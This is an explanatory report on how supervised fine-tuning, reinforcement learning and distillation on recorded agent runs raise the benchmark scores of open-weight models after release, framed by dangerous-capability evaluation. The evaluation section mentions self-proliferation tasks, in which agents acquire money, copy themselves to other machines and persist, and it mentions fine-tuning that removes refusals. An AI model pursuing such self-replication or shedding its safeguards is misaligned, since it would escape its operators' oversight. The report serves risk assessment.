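# How fine-tuning and distillation raise the agentic skill of open-weight models after release

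## Open-weight models, pre-release tests and what can change afterwards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Open-weight language models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers often test a model for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, and record the scores. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further, and the recorded scores may no longer reflect what it can do. Agents are language models that work through long tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. The problem is greatest for them because cheap further training has improved some of them considerably.

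### What publishing the weights allows

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. Their developers release the weights but keep the training data and the training pipeline. Anyone with the weights can still run the model on their own machines, copy it, share it and train it further. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists other differences from closed models. Open-weight models are more widely accessible, allow more customisation, and can be used and adapted locally, but their developers can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. Much of the benefit comes from the freedom to adapt models and run them locally. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who adapt a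 model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and users who keep sensitive data on their own computers.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but copies remain on private disks and other sites, and nobody has to install a corrected version. Developers can postpone publishing the weights but can't undo it, so some wait. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, did this with its GLM-5.3 model. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full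 weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than the original training used. It can remove safeguards, so that a model stops refusing requests it could already fulfil. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Fine-tuning can also add skill, so that a model succeeds at tasks it used to fail. A refusal and a failure both score zero in a test, so a tester who wants to measure skill first has to stop the model from refusing.

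Tse and colleagues distinguish groups by their ability to fine-tune: ordinary users, who run what they download; skilled developers with one machine's worth of AI chips; professional teams that can retrain a whole model and build agents around it; and actors with resources close to the original developer's. Fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial hardware and expertise. But the risk depends on the most capable party willing to share, because once one team publishes its modified version, people who could never have produced it can download it.

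### How an agent works

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, called a harness or scaffold, carries out its text as actions and feeds back the results. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminus 2, the harness that accompanies the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Terminus 2 gives the model a single tool, a terminal session (a text window for typing commands to a computer) inside a sealed-off container. At each step, the harness sends the model the current terminal output. The model replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to type next and a flag for whether the task is complete.

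In an invented example, a model must install a small Python package called `shapes` and make it work with the current version of NumPy, a library for numerical work. The model first runs `pip install .`, and the terminal shows a successful installation. A careless run would end there, but the model then runs `python -c "import shapes"`, which fails with the error `module 'numpy' has no attribute 'int'` because the package relies on a name that NumPy has since dropped. The model runs `grep -rn "np.int" .` to find the lines that contain the old name, replaces it, and repeats the installation and import, this time without an error. It then sets the completion flag, and a test script determines whether the task counts as solved.

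Every command after the first depended on output that did not exist when the run began. This dependence makes long-horizon tasks hard. Such tasks have many dependent steps or would take a skilled person hours. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the agent has the same independent probability of getting each step right. If that probability is 95%, the agent finishes the task about 8% of the time, and if it is 99%, about 61% of the time. Real agents can recover from mistakes, as the one above did, so their success depends less strictly on getting every step right. Still, a modest improvement in each step can greatly raise the final score.

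A trajectory is the full record of a run: the task, the model's reasoning, its commands and the terminal's output. Trajectories are also used for training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer gives the model example outputs and adjusts its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce each next piece of the example. SFT on runs like the one above should make the model more likely to check an installation before it reports success. SFT requires good examples, but it doesn't require a live computer environment during training.

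Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at tasks instead of on examples to copy. An automatic check, such as a test script, scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Every attempt requires a working environment, and the model must succeed at least occasionally, because the algorithm has little to reinforce when attempts keep failing.

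Distillation trains a student model on what a teacher model produces, either its written outputs or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. SFT on trajectories is therefore also distillation when a different, stronger model produced them. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the outputs and the teacher scores or corrects them.

### The benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks drawn from real bug reports in public Python projects. The agent receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to fix the bug. Its fix passes if tests it does not see show that the bug is gone and that whatever worked before still works.

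Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, each with a written instruction, a container holding the necessary files, a test script and a reference solution. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists twenty of them, including modernising a COBOL program (rated easy), fitting Raman spectra (medium) and repairing the memory management of the OCaml programming language (hard). *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, solved 21 tasks (58%) in a subset of 36 when run in an unmodified Terminus 2. On the full set, one task is worth about 1.1 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models may be chance. *TerminalWorld* (2026) also cautions that tasks in terminal benchmarks often diverge from what developers do in practice, so a high score may not reflect competence at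 routine work.

Capture-the-flag challenges come from security training. Someone sets up a program or server with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of characters, the flag, behind it. The solver proves the break-in by submitting the flag, which makes scoring simple. The exercise is easier than a real attack in one respect, because the solver knows that a weakness exists.

Self-proliferation tasks test whether an agent could keep itself running without its operators by acquiring money or computing power, copying itself to another machine and persisting there. An early suite by Kinniment and colleagues included searching a file system for a password, creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a rented server. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) write in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that agents at the time generally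 completed the easiest tasks but never the harder ones.

### Negative results and elicitation

Testers cannot have a model build a weapon to find out whether it could, so they give it proxy tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes several formats, including multiple-choice questions, agent tasks, and trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help. The company prefers measures that show gradual progress, such as milestones within an agent task, to a pass or fail result.

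*Safety Cases* (2024) explains why it is harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. A developer can demonstrate a capability by having the model perform the relevant tasks. If the model fails, it may not have revealed all it can do, or someone might be able to modify it until it succeeds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

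Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full capability in a test, through better prompts, a better harness, more computation per answer or fine-tuning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a case in which Glazunov and Brand improved performance on the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2 by up to twenty times, with changes that included tool use and step-by-step reasoning. DeepMind's standard is that testers should look for the score a model could reach with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Such an actor can alter the weights of an open-weight model, so the standard includes fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues, writing about open release, likewise would judge a model by what a well-resourced party could extract from it, not by its behaviour as released. How much effort is enough remains unsettled. Some further improvement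 is always possible, and DeepMind thinks that requiring testers to outdo every likely attacker would probably be too conservative to be a good use of safety work.

### Where the concern came from

In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model without a repeat of its costly initial training: tools, prompting, scaffolding, selection among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Ten points on one benchmark may mean much more than ten points on another, so they converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Let a model trained with an amount of computation C score p without the enhancement and p* with it. Let C′ be the computation that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*. Then

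CEG = C′ / C.

One of their estimates compares a 20-point gain in a mathematics score from roughly 200 times more training computation with an 8-point gain from a better-trained checker of candidate solutions. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the checker has a CEG of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. The review's closest example to present-day distillation was Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its CEG was about 10, for about 2.5% of its original training computation. Davidson and colleagues had no great confidence in any single figure. They ran no experiments themselves, and they warned that researchers tend to report the benchmarks that favour their method. A high CEG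 can also mean only that extra computation does little to improve the benchmark score. For many agents, CEG cannot be calculated because a bare language model cannot run code or browse the web, so there is no unenhanced model to compare. They still concluded that testers should treat a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound, and that developers could add a safety buffer by starting protective measures at a score below the one they consider dangerous.

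In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, measured how much post-training and a better harness each improved agents built on GPT-4. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, web research and two very easy hacking challenges, and allowed each run 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). METR first tested successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple harness. The raw version, before any post-training, solved about 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version solved about 30%. METR put the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 percentage points, comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. It then kept the June version and improved the harness with a better format for tool calls, more tools, and finally a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight proposed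 actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

METR read this as tentative evidence that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once someone has fine-tuned it competently for agency. The 26 points may be somewhat too high, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The 8 points may be too low, because METR did not use training methods that open weights permit. It had to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, which supported only supervised fine-tuning, and it did not train the acting model on demonstrations.

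Since then open-weight models have come much closer to the frontier; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead. Researchers with full access to the weights have also begun to run the missing experiment. At Nvidia, Pi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a model that Alibaba had already post-trained, on terminal trajectories. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%, or from three to about 24 of the 89 tasks. This need not contradict METR, because a model that starts at three tasks has probably not had much competent training for terminal work. OpenAI, however, reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach its threshold for high capability.

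Results like these are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Write S(M, T, H) for the share of a task set T that a model M solves in a harness H, and M′ for the same model after fine-tuning. The gain, in percentage points, is

G = S(M′, T, H) − S(M, T, H).

The two terms may differ only in the weights. A new harness, a larger token budget or extra attempts at each task would mix in the effect that METR measured separately. The training data must also exclude the test tasks, which is why Pi and colleagues included a decontamination step. For any released model, the question is then how large G can become, and whether it stays large when T consists of dangerous tasks rather than ordinary programming.

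## Training on recorded agent runs

Pi and colleagues obtained their 24-point gain by supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train open-weight models as software engineering agents. A team collects tasks that a program can check, has an agent attempt them, chooses which recorded runs to keep, and trains the model on those. The training step is fairly standard, and most research since 2024 has focused on the tasks and the choice of runs.

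### Collecting tasks and runs

A training task needs an environment in which an agent can work and a way to check whether it succeeded. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 2,438 such tasks from real changes to 11 public Python projects. For each task, they installed the right version of every dependency and confirmed that the developer's fix made more tests pass. This took about 200 hours of human work, and the environments fill 6 terabytes.

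Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order by getting a project running first and then adding bugs to it. Some bugs came from a language model that rewrote a function badly or undid an earlier improvement, and others came from a script that deleted a loop or changed an operator. The team kept a change only if it made at least one previously passing test fail, so the same test could later check a repair. A language model then wrote the bug report. They made 50,137 tasks from 128 projects, spending $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time.

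Bugs made by the script's random changes trained a model about as well as real bugs restored by undoing improvements. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 507 successful runs for each kind of bug. The model solved 8.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on the random changes and 9.2% after training on the undone improvements, a difference well within the margin of error. It solved 5.7% after training on bugs that a language model had inserted on request.

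Automatic checks can be faulty, however, and without an audit they can let failed runs into a training set as successes. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had one language model create terminal tasks and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, audit them. The audit flagged 76.4% of the tasks for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for starting files that gave away the answer. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the faulty tasks where possible and dropped the rest.

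The next step is to record the runs, usually with a stronger model as the agent. Yang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their main dataset and allowed each attempt 75 steps and $2. From 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, they kept only the 6,457 successful runs (36%), a method called rejection sampling. They found that repeated successes on easy tasks made the trained model worse, so they also capped each task at three runs, which left 5,016.

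### The training loss

For training, each run becomes one long sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −Σ m_t log π(x_t | x_before_t).

Here π(x_t | x_before_t) is the probability the model assigns to token x_t, given everything earlier in the run. The mask m_t is 1 on tokens the agent wrote, both reasoning and commands, and 0 on the task text and tool output. An agent-written token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

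Take the earlier example of the `shapes` package, shortened to three turns and with invented numbers:

| Part of the run | Tokens | m | Average −log π | Added to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | 60 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Command to install the package | 40 | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Report of a successful installation | 100 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Command to import the package | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 27 |
| NumPy error message | 80 | 0 | – | 0 |
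| Commands to replace the old name and try again | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |

The loss of 60 comes from 120 of the 360 tokens. The import command is the agent's shortest turn but adds the most to the loss, because the student model gave a low probability to testing a package that had just installed without errors. Training therefore pushes the model most strongly towards running that check.

The masked text still affects training because the error message is part of the context for the last turn, so the model learns to make this repair in response to this error. If the mask were also 1 on terminal output, those 180 tokens would outnumber the agent's 120, and much of the training would go into predicting text that a real terminal supplies.

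The formula has no term for success, so a useless command in a successful run counts as much as the command that fixed the bug. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness that SFT shares with other forms of imitation. During training, the student predicts each step from the demonstrator's earlier steps, but in use it has to continue from its own. One mistake can take it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another.

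### The first results

In SWE-Gym (December 2024), Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter programming model from Alibaba, on 491 successful runs sampled from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 13.6 points. On SWE-bench Lite, a separate selection of 300 easier tasks, its score rose from 3.0% to 15.3%. Both gains are smaller than the maximum of 19 points given in the abstract.

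In April 2025, Yang and colleagues trained the same base model on their 5,016 runs and reported a gain of 33.4 points, which implies a starting score of 6.8%.

| SWE-bench Verified | Harness | Runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | OpenHands | 491 | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | SWE-agent | 500 | 6.8% | 28.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | SWE-agent | 5,016 | 6.8% | 40.2% |

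The difference between the last two rows can't be attributed to ten times more data alone, because the 500 runs came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on randomly chosen tasks, whereas the 5,016 came from the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and favoured the kinds of bug that had worked best in earlier trials. Pan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training on a quarter, a half and all of their own 491 runs. The score rose with each increase and showed no sign of levelling off.

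Adding more successful runs did not always help, though. Pan and colleagues had their fine-tuned model attempt the training tasks, collected 868 successes, and trained the base model on these and the original 491. The score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. All the added runs had passed their tests, so a run's value as training data must depend on something other than success.

### Which tasks and which runs

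The most systematic study of this question is *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), released in June 2026 by the OpenThoughts-Agent project. The team ran more than 100 experiments, varying one part of the pipeline at a time. In a typical experiment, they generated 10,000 runs in the Terminus 2 harness, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, and tested the resulting model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and OpenThoughts-TBLite, a faster substitute for Terminal-Bench with 100 terminal tasks. The model attempted each test task three times. In most experiments, the training runs came from GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.AI. When the team compared models as teachers, the strongest model was not the best teacher.

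They first compared 95 sources of tasks. No other choice in the pipeline made as much difference:

| Source of tasks (rank of 95) | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (1) | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| Questions from the computer-help site Super User (2) | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| Questions from a forum on the cryptocurrency Tezos (3) | 16.3% | 9.4% |
| AgentTuning-OS, an older set of operating-system tasks (95) | 0.0% | 0.4% |

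The same amount of training produced anything from a moderately useful agent to one that solved almost nothing. Qwen3-8B as released scored 5.3% and 1.5% on these two benchmarks, so training on the worst source made it worse. The best source differed by benchmark, with bug-fixing tasks helping most on SWE-bench and questions about running a computer helping most on Terminal-Bench. Differences among the top sources are weak evidence, because the standard error on Terminal-Bench was a little over one point, and with 95 candidates some will rank high by luck.

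Training on a mixture of the four best sources gave a score of 29.3% on SWE-bench, about level with SWE-smith alone (30.7% in this round), and 8.2% on Terminal-Bench, better than the 4.5% from SWE-smith alone. Using a language model to clarify the tasks or make them harder gave no reliable improvement at this scale.

Raoof and colleagues compared three simple filters for choosing training runs: dropping runs that hit the time limit, dropping runs in which the agent handed work to a second agent, and dropping runs of fewer than five turns. None of these filters depends on whether a run solved its task. The five-turn filter gave the best scores on all three benchmarks.

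Longer runs contain more text, so the team tested whether the filter helped only by adding training tokens. They built two training sets of about 145 million tokens each, one with 9,859 runs of at least five turns and the other with 14,470 runs chosen at random. The model trained on the longer runs scored 24.7% on SWE-bench, against 19.3% for the model trained on random runs, and 10.9% against 7.1% on Terminal-Bench. The difference on TBLite was within the noise. The extra text therefore doesn't fully explain the filter's benefit. Runs of four turns or fewer give the agent few chances to read an unexpected result and change its approach, and examples of this may be the most useful ones for the student model.

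Raoof and colleagues then enlarged the training set for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B. The easiest way was to record more runs on the tasks they already had, but scores stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 runs. Over that range, the SWE-bench score rose by 3 points and the Terminal-Bench score fell by 2, both within the margin of error. The Tezos forum had supplied only 997 different tasks, so a training set that large repeated each one many times. Adding more task sources didn't reliably help either. Eight sources did about as well as four, and sixteen did worse.

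Rewording the task descriptions worked better. A language model rewrote the 997 Tezos tasks into more than 21,000 versions without adding new problems. With these in the mixture, going from 31,600 to 100,000 runs added 7.7 points on SWE-bench and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The team's conclusion that too little variety in the task descriptions had caused the plateau is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because the enlarged set also gave more runs to tasks that a small GPT-5 model answered at greater length.

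### Passing runs and instructive runs

A run that passes the tests can still be a poor training example. *From Patches to Trajectories* examined successful runs on SWE-Gym tasks by two strong open-weight teacher models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-5. Between 7% and 10% of these runs used all 100 permitted steps without finishing normally and passed the tests more or less by accident. A similar share of file views showed text the agent had already seen. A bigger problem was that the teacher produced no passing run on 65% to 70% of the tasks, so rejection sampling kept nothing from those tasks.

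The paper addresses this by using the developer's real fix, which the usual pipeline ignores, as an answer key while preparing the training runs. The student never sees the fix. Simply showing it to the teacher would produce runs that go straight to the right line for no visible reason, and a student that copied them would learn to guess. The method, called P2T, therefore works in two phases.

In the first phase, language models break the fix down into facts and intermediate results that a solver would have to establish, such as the fact that a certain function receives an empty list. There are typically 18 of these items per task, and a graph records which depend on which others. Each step in a run then gets a progress score, which is the number of items it newly establishes divided by the number of remaining items whose prerequisites were already established. If there are three such items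 and the step establishes one, it scores 1/3. If it establishes an item whose prerequisites are still missing, it scores zero.

In the second phase, a teacher that cannot see the fix proposes several continuations of up to ten steps. The method may replace one step in a continuation to steer it towards an item within reach, but it rejects replacements that mention files or draw conclusions which nothing in the run so far supports. Among the candidates it applies the rule

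choose τ with the smallest Len(τ), subject to Eff(τ) ≥ η,

where τ is a candidate, Len is its length, Eff is its total progress and η is a minimum. It keeps the first half of the winner and repeats the process from there. The finished run must still pass the tests.

With Qwen3-Coder-480B as teacher, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on ordinary passing runs. Training on the same number of P2T runs raised this to 42.4%, and training on the full P2T set raised it to 50.4%. A simpler method, which leaves turns that led to a tool error out of the training loss, reached 40.6%, and it added at most one point in all of the paper's comparisons.

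The paper attributes the gain to better individual runs rather than more of them. Its figures only partly support this. Each score comes from a single attempt at 500 tasks, which implies a standard error of about two points, so a 2.8-point difference in one comparison could be chance. The difference had the same sign for both students, both teachers and both versions of SWE-bench. But the other 8 points appeared only when the number of runs grew. The hard tasks covered by the extra runs cannot fully explain their value, because the smaller set was a random sample of the full one and should have included such tasks too. P2T's main advantage may be that it can produce usable runs where the teacher alone fails. Additional ordinary attempts by the teacher, using the same amount of compute, did not close the gap.

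Removing parts of the method showed more clearly that the quality of single steps matters. When the method no longer rejected unsupported steps, the score fell from 50.4% to 43.2%. When it picked at random among equally effective candidates instead of taking the shortest, the score fell to 48.8%.

This preference for short runs is compatible with the five-turn filter of Raoof and colleagues, which removes runs that end almost at once. P2T removes repetition from long runs, and its training runs still averaged more than 50 steps.

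### What the model learns

Fine-tuning might teach a model the format of the harness, better working habits or new technical knowledge. Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence on format, because they tested the same model in two harnesses before fine-tuning it. It solved 3.0% of SWE-bench Lite in OpenHands, where the model has to plan the whole job, and 19.0% in MoatlessTools, which takes it through fixed stages. Changing the harness added 16 points, more than the 12.3 points that fine-tuning added in OpenHands. The model could evidently fix many more bugs than its OpenHands score suggested, but it could not work well in an open-ended harness.

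Fine-tuning also made agents less likely to get stuck repeating themselves. On SWE-bench Verified, Pan and colleagues found that the share of runs in which an agent repeated the same action three times in a row fell from 39.6% to 21.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 29.4% to 23.8% for the 32-billion one. The share of runs that ended without any edits fell from 44.9% to 14.5% for the 14-billion model. The reduction in these failures can't explain the whole gain in solved tasks, because the largest model ended slightly more runs without an edit after training and still solved nearly three times as many tasks.

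*From Patches to Trajectories* found that a student model learned to work in fewer steps from its training data. On tasks that both students solved, the one trained on P2T runs took about 10% fewer steps than the one trained on ordinary passing runs and made a fifth fewer repeat file views, even though it wasn't instructed to be brief during the test.

The evidence that training adds new knowledge is weaker. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith both exclude the projects in SWE-bench, so the models did not improve by studying the code they were later tested on. Tasks from a cryptocurrency forum were among the most useful for general terminal work, and thousands of rewordings of the same 997 problems continued to help. These results are easier to explain if the models mainly learned format and habits rather than facts. Still, no experiment here separates the effects of format, habits and knowledge, and runs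 by a stronger model may well teach debugging techniques that the student model did not have.

How far training on recorded agent runs could raise a dangerous capability depends partly on what the model lacks. A model that has the relevant knowledge but loses track of its work could improve greatly after training on a few thousand runs of ordinary programming tasks. If the model doesn't know a particular attack technique, it is unlikely to learn the technique from runs that don't include it.

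### Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

RL, which uses the model's own attempts instead of recorded runs, seeks to maximise the expected reward E[r(x, y)]. Here x is the task, y is the attempt, and r is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Raoof and colleagues used a method called RLOO, which makes eight attempts at each task and compares every attempt with the other seven:

A_i = r_i − (average reward of the other attempts).

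Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its A_i is 1 and each failure's is −1/7, before rescaling. If all eight fail, every A_i is zero, which is why RL needs at least occasional successes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time fails all eight attempts on 92% of tasks, compared with 10% for a model that succeeds 25% of the time.

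Raoof and colleagues saw this dependence on the starting point in Qwen3-8B, which they trained with RL both directly and after a modest SFT stage on SWE-smith tasks. All scores are from Terminus 2:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| RL only | 1.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| Modest SFT | 23.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
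| Modest SFT, then RL | 35.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% |

RL alone raised the average of the three scores by about one point and lowered the SWE-bench score. After SFT, RL added 12 points on SWE-bench and nearly 7 on Terminal-Bench. The 12-point figure is probably too high, since RL added 5.4 points on all 500 SWE-bench tasks with each model in its best harness. That smaller gain is still a real improvement, because repeated RL runs differed by about two points. Raoof and colleagues also say that "undertrained" SFT models benefit more from RL. Their comparison shows that some SFT helped, but it includes no RL run that started from a more heavily trained model.

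RL and SFT also need different tasks. The pymethods2test collection ranked 85th of the 95 sources for SFT but first of the eight that Raoof and colleagues tried for RL. SWE-smith, the best source for SFT, came sixth for RL. The pymethods2test tasks are short programming puzzles in which the agent writes a single function, usually about 20 lines long, so a recorded solution shows little about how to work through a large project. The puzzles suit RL because their tests are reliable and the model succeeded about half the time, so most groups of attempts contained both successes and failures.

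RL on these puzzles made the model better at repairing large projects, although the puzzles don't involve searching through a project or editing several files. This is further evidence that training changes habits. On SWE-bench tasks, the model made 31% more tool calls after RL and corrected itself 81% more often. Training on freelance jobs instead taught the model to work in fewer steps with fewer corrections. The longer style became a problem late in the training on puzzles, when about 80% of attempts ran out of time and the average reward fell from 0.51 to 0.14.

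Ivison and colleagues show that RL can improve a released model without further SFT. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a newer Alibaba model of similar size, with RL on 13,565 generated terminal tasks. In their own simple harness, its score rose from 49.4% to 65.6% on TBLite and from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. The trained model scored 33% on version 2.0. The TBLite result is somewhat inflated because the team used that benchmark to decide which stage of training to keep.

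Their choice of tasks was not essential. When they applied the same procedure to twelve earlier or competing datasets, all but one also raised the model's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The best reached 28.8%, statistically indistinguishable from their own result.

RL most likely worked here and not on Qwen3-8B because Qwen3.5-9B was a stronger agent to begin with. Before further training, it solved about half of TBLite, against 1.3% for the older model, so its attempts included many successes to reinforce. Part of that difference comes from the harness. Ivison and colleagues found Terminus 2 fragile with small models because it makes them type raw keystrokes into the terminal. Even with the stronger model, all attempts failed on roughly 40% of the training tasks, and the procedure discarded those groups of attempts. Further improving a released model that already works as an agent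 therefore requires checkable tasks and computing power, but not recorded runs from a stronger model.

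## Training on written-out reasoning

A model can also learn from examples that contain no actions. Each example has a question, a reasoning trace that may run to thousands of tokens, and a final answer. The loss is the same as for agent runs, but the mask is simpler. It is 0 on the question and 1 on everything after it, because there is no terminal output to mask. The data are also easier to make, since nobody has to build containers and one call to a teacher model produces a complete example.

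Without an environment, though, the examples can show only some kinds of checking. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model counting the letter r in "raspberry". It counts two, continues after the word "Wait", rereads the question and counts three. The question contained everything it needed to find the mistake. In the earlier `shapes` example, the agent could discover that the package relied on a name NumPy had removed only by running the import and reading the error.

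### DeepSeek-R1 and s1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used RL to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model without post-training, to produce long reasoning. It rewarded correct final answers in the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer during training and more often included checks and alternative approaches.

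DeepSeek added further stages of training to this approach to produce the released model R1. It then distilled R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), about 600,000 of these contained reasoning and the rest covered other tasks, such as writing.

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how few training examples would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace for each. After removing badly formatted examples, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer. They chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26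 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. At the same rate, 800,000 examples would take over 5,000 GPU-hours.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with its base model and with a model of the same size distilled from R1, using benchmarks that included MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

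| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| R1 distilled into a 32B Qwen model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Budget forcing controls the length of the reasoning while the model runs. If the trace gets too long, the program around the model inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. To prolong the reasoning, the program suppresses that marker and adds "Wait". Because budget forcing doesn't change the weights, its gain is counted separately from the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the AIME score by 23.3 points, or seven more problems out of 30, and budget forcing added another two problems.

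In January 2025, these were remarkable scores for models that anyone could download. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 44.6% on the same AIME problems, and its successor, o1, had scored 74.4%. The downloadable models' scores are now a poor guide to what a small open-weight model can do, at least in software work. R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Raoof and colleagues measured 49.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, released about a year later, although the harnesses may differ. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the next version of s1, s1.1, replaced the Gemini traces with traces from R1.

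### Reasoning models as agents

DeepSeek did not present R1 as an agent. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the model could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering. DeepSeek explained that it had done little RL on software engineering tasks because the tests take too long to run. Scores from intermediate versions suggest that training on reasoning still improved software engineering somewhat. The first RL stage, which concentrated on reasoning, raised the AIME score by 15 points and the SWE-bench Verified score by 5, from 39.6% to 44.6%.

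Smaller reasoning models did far worse when Raoof and colleagues tested them as agents. The average in this table covers seven benchmarks. In the function-calling test, a model must turn an instruction into a correctly written tool call.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Function calling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
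| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 2.2% | 34.4% | 10.2% |

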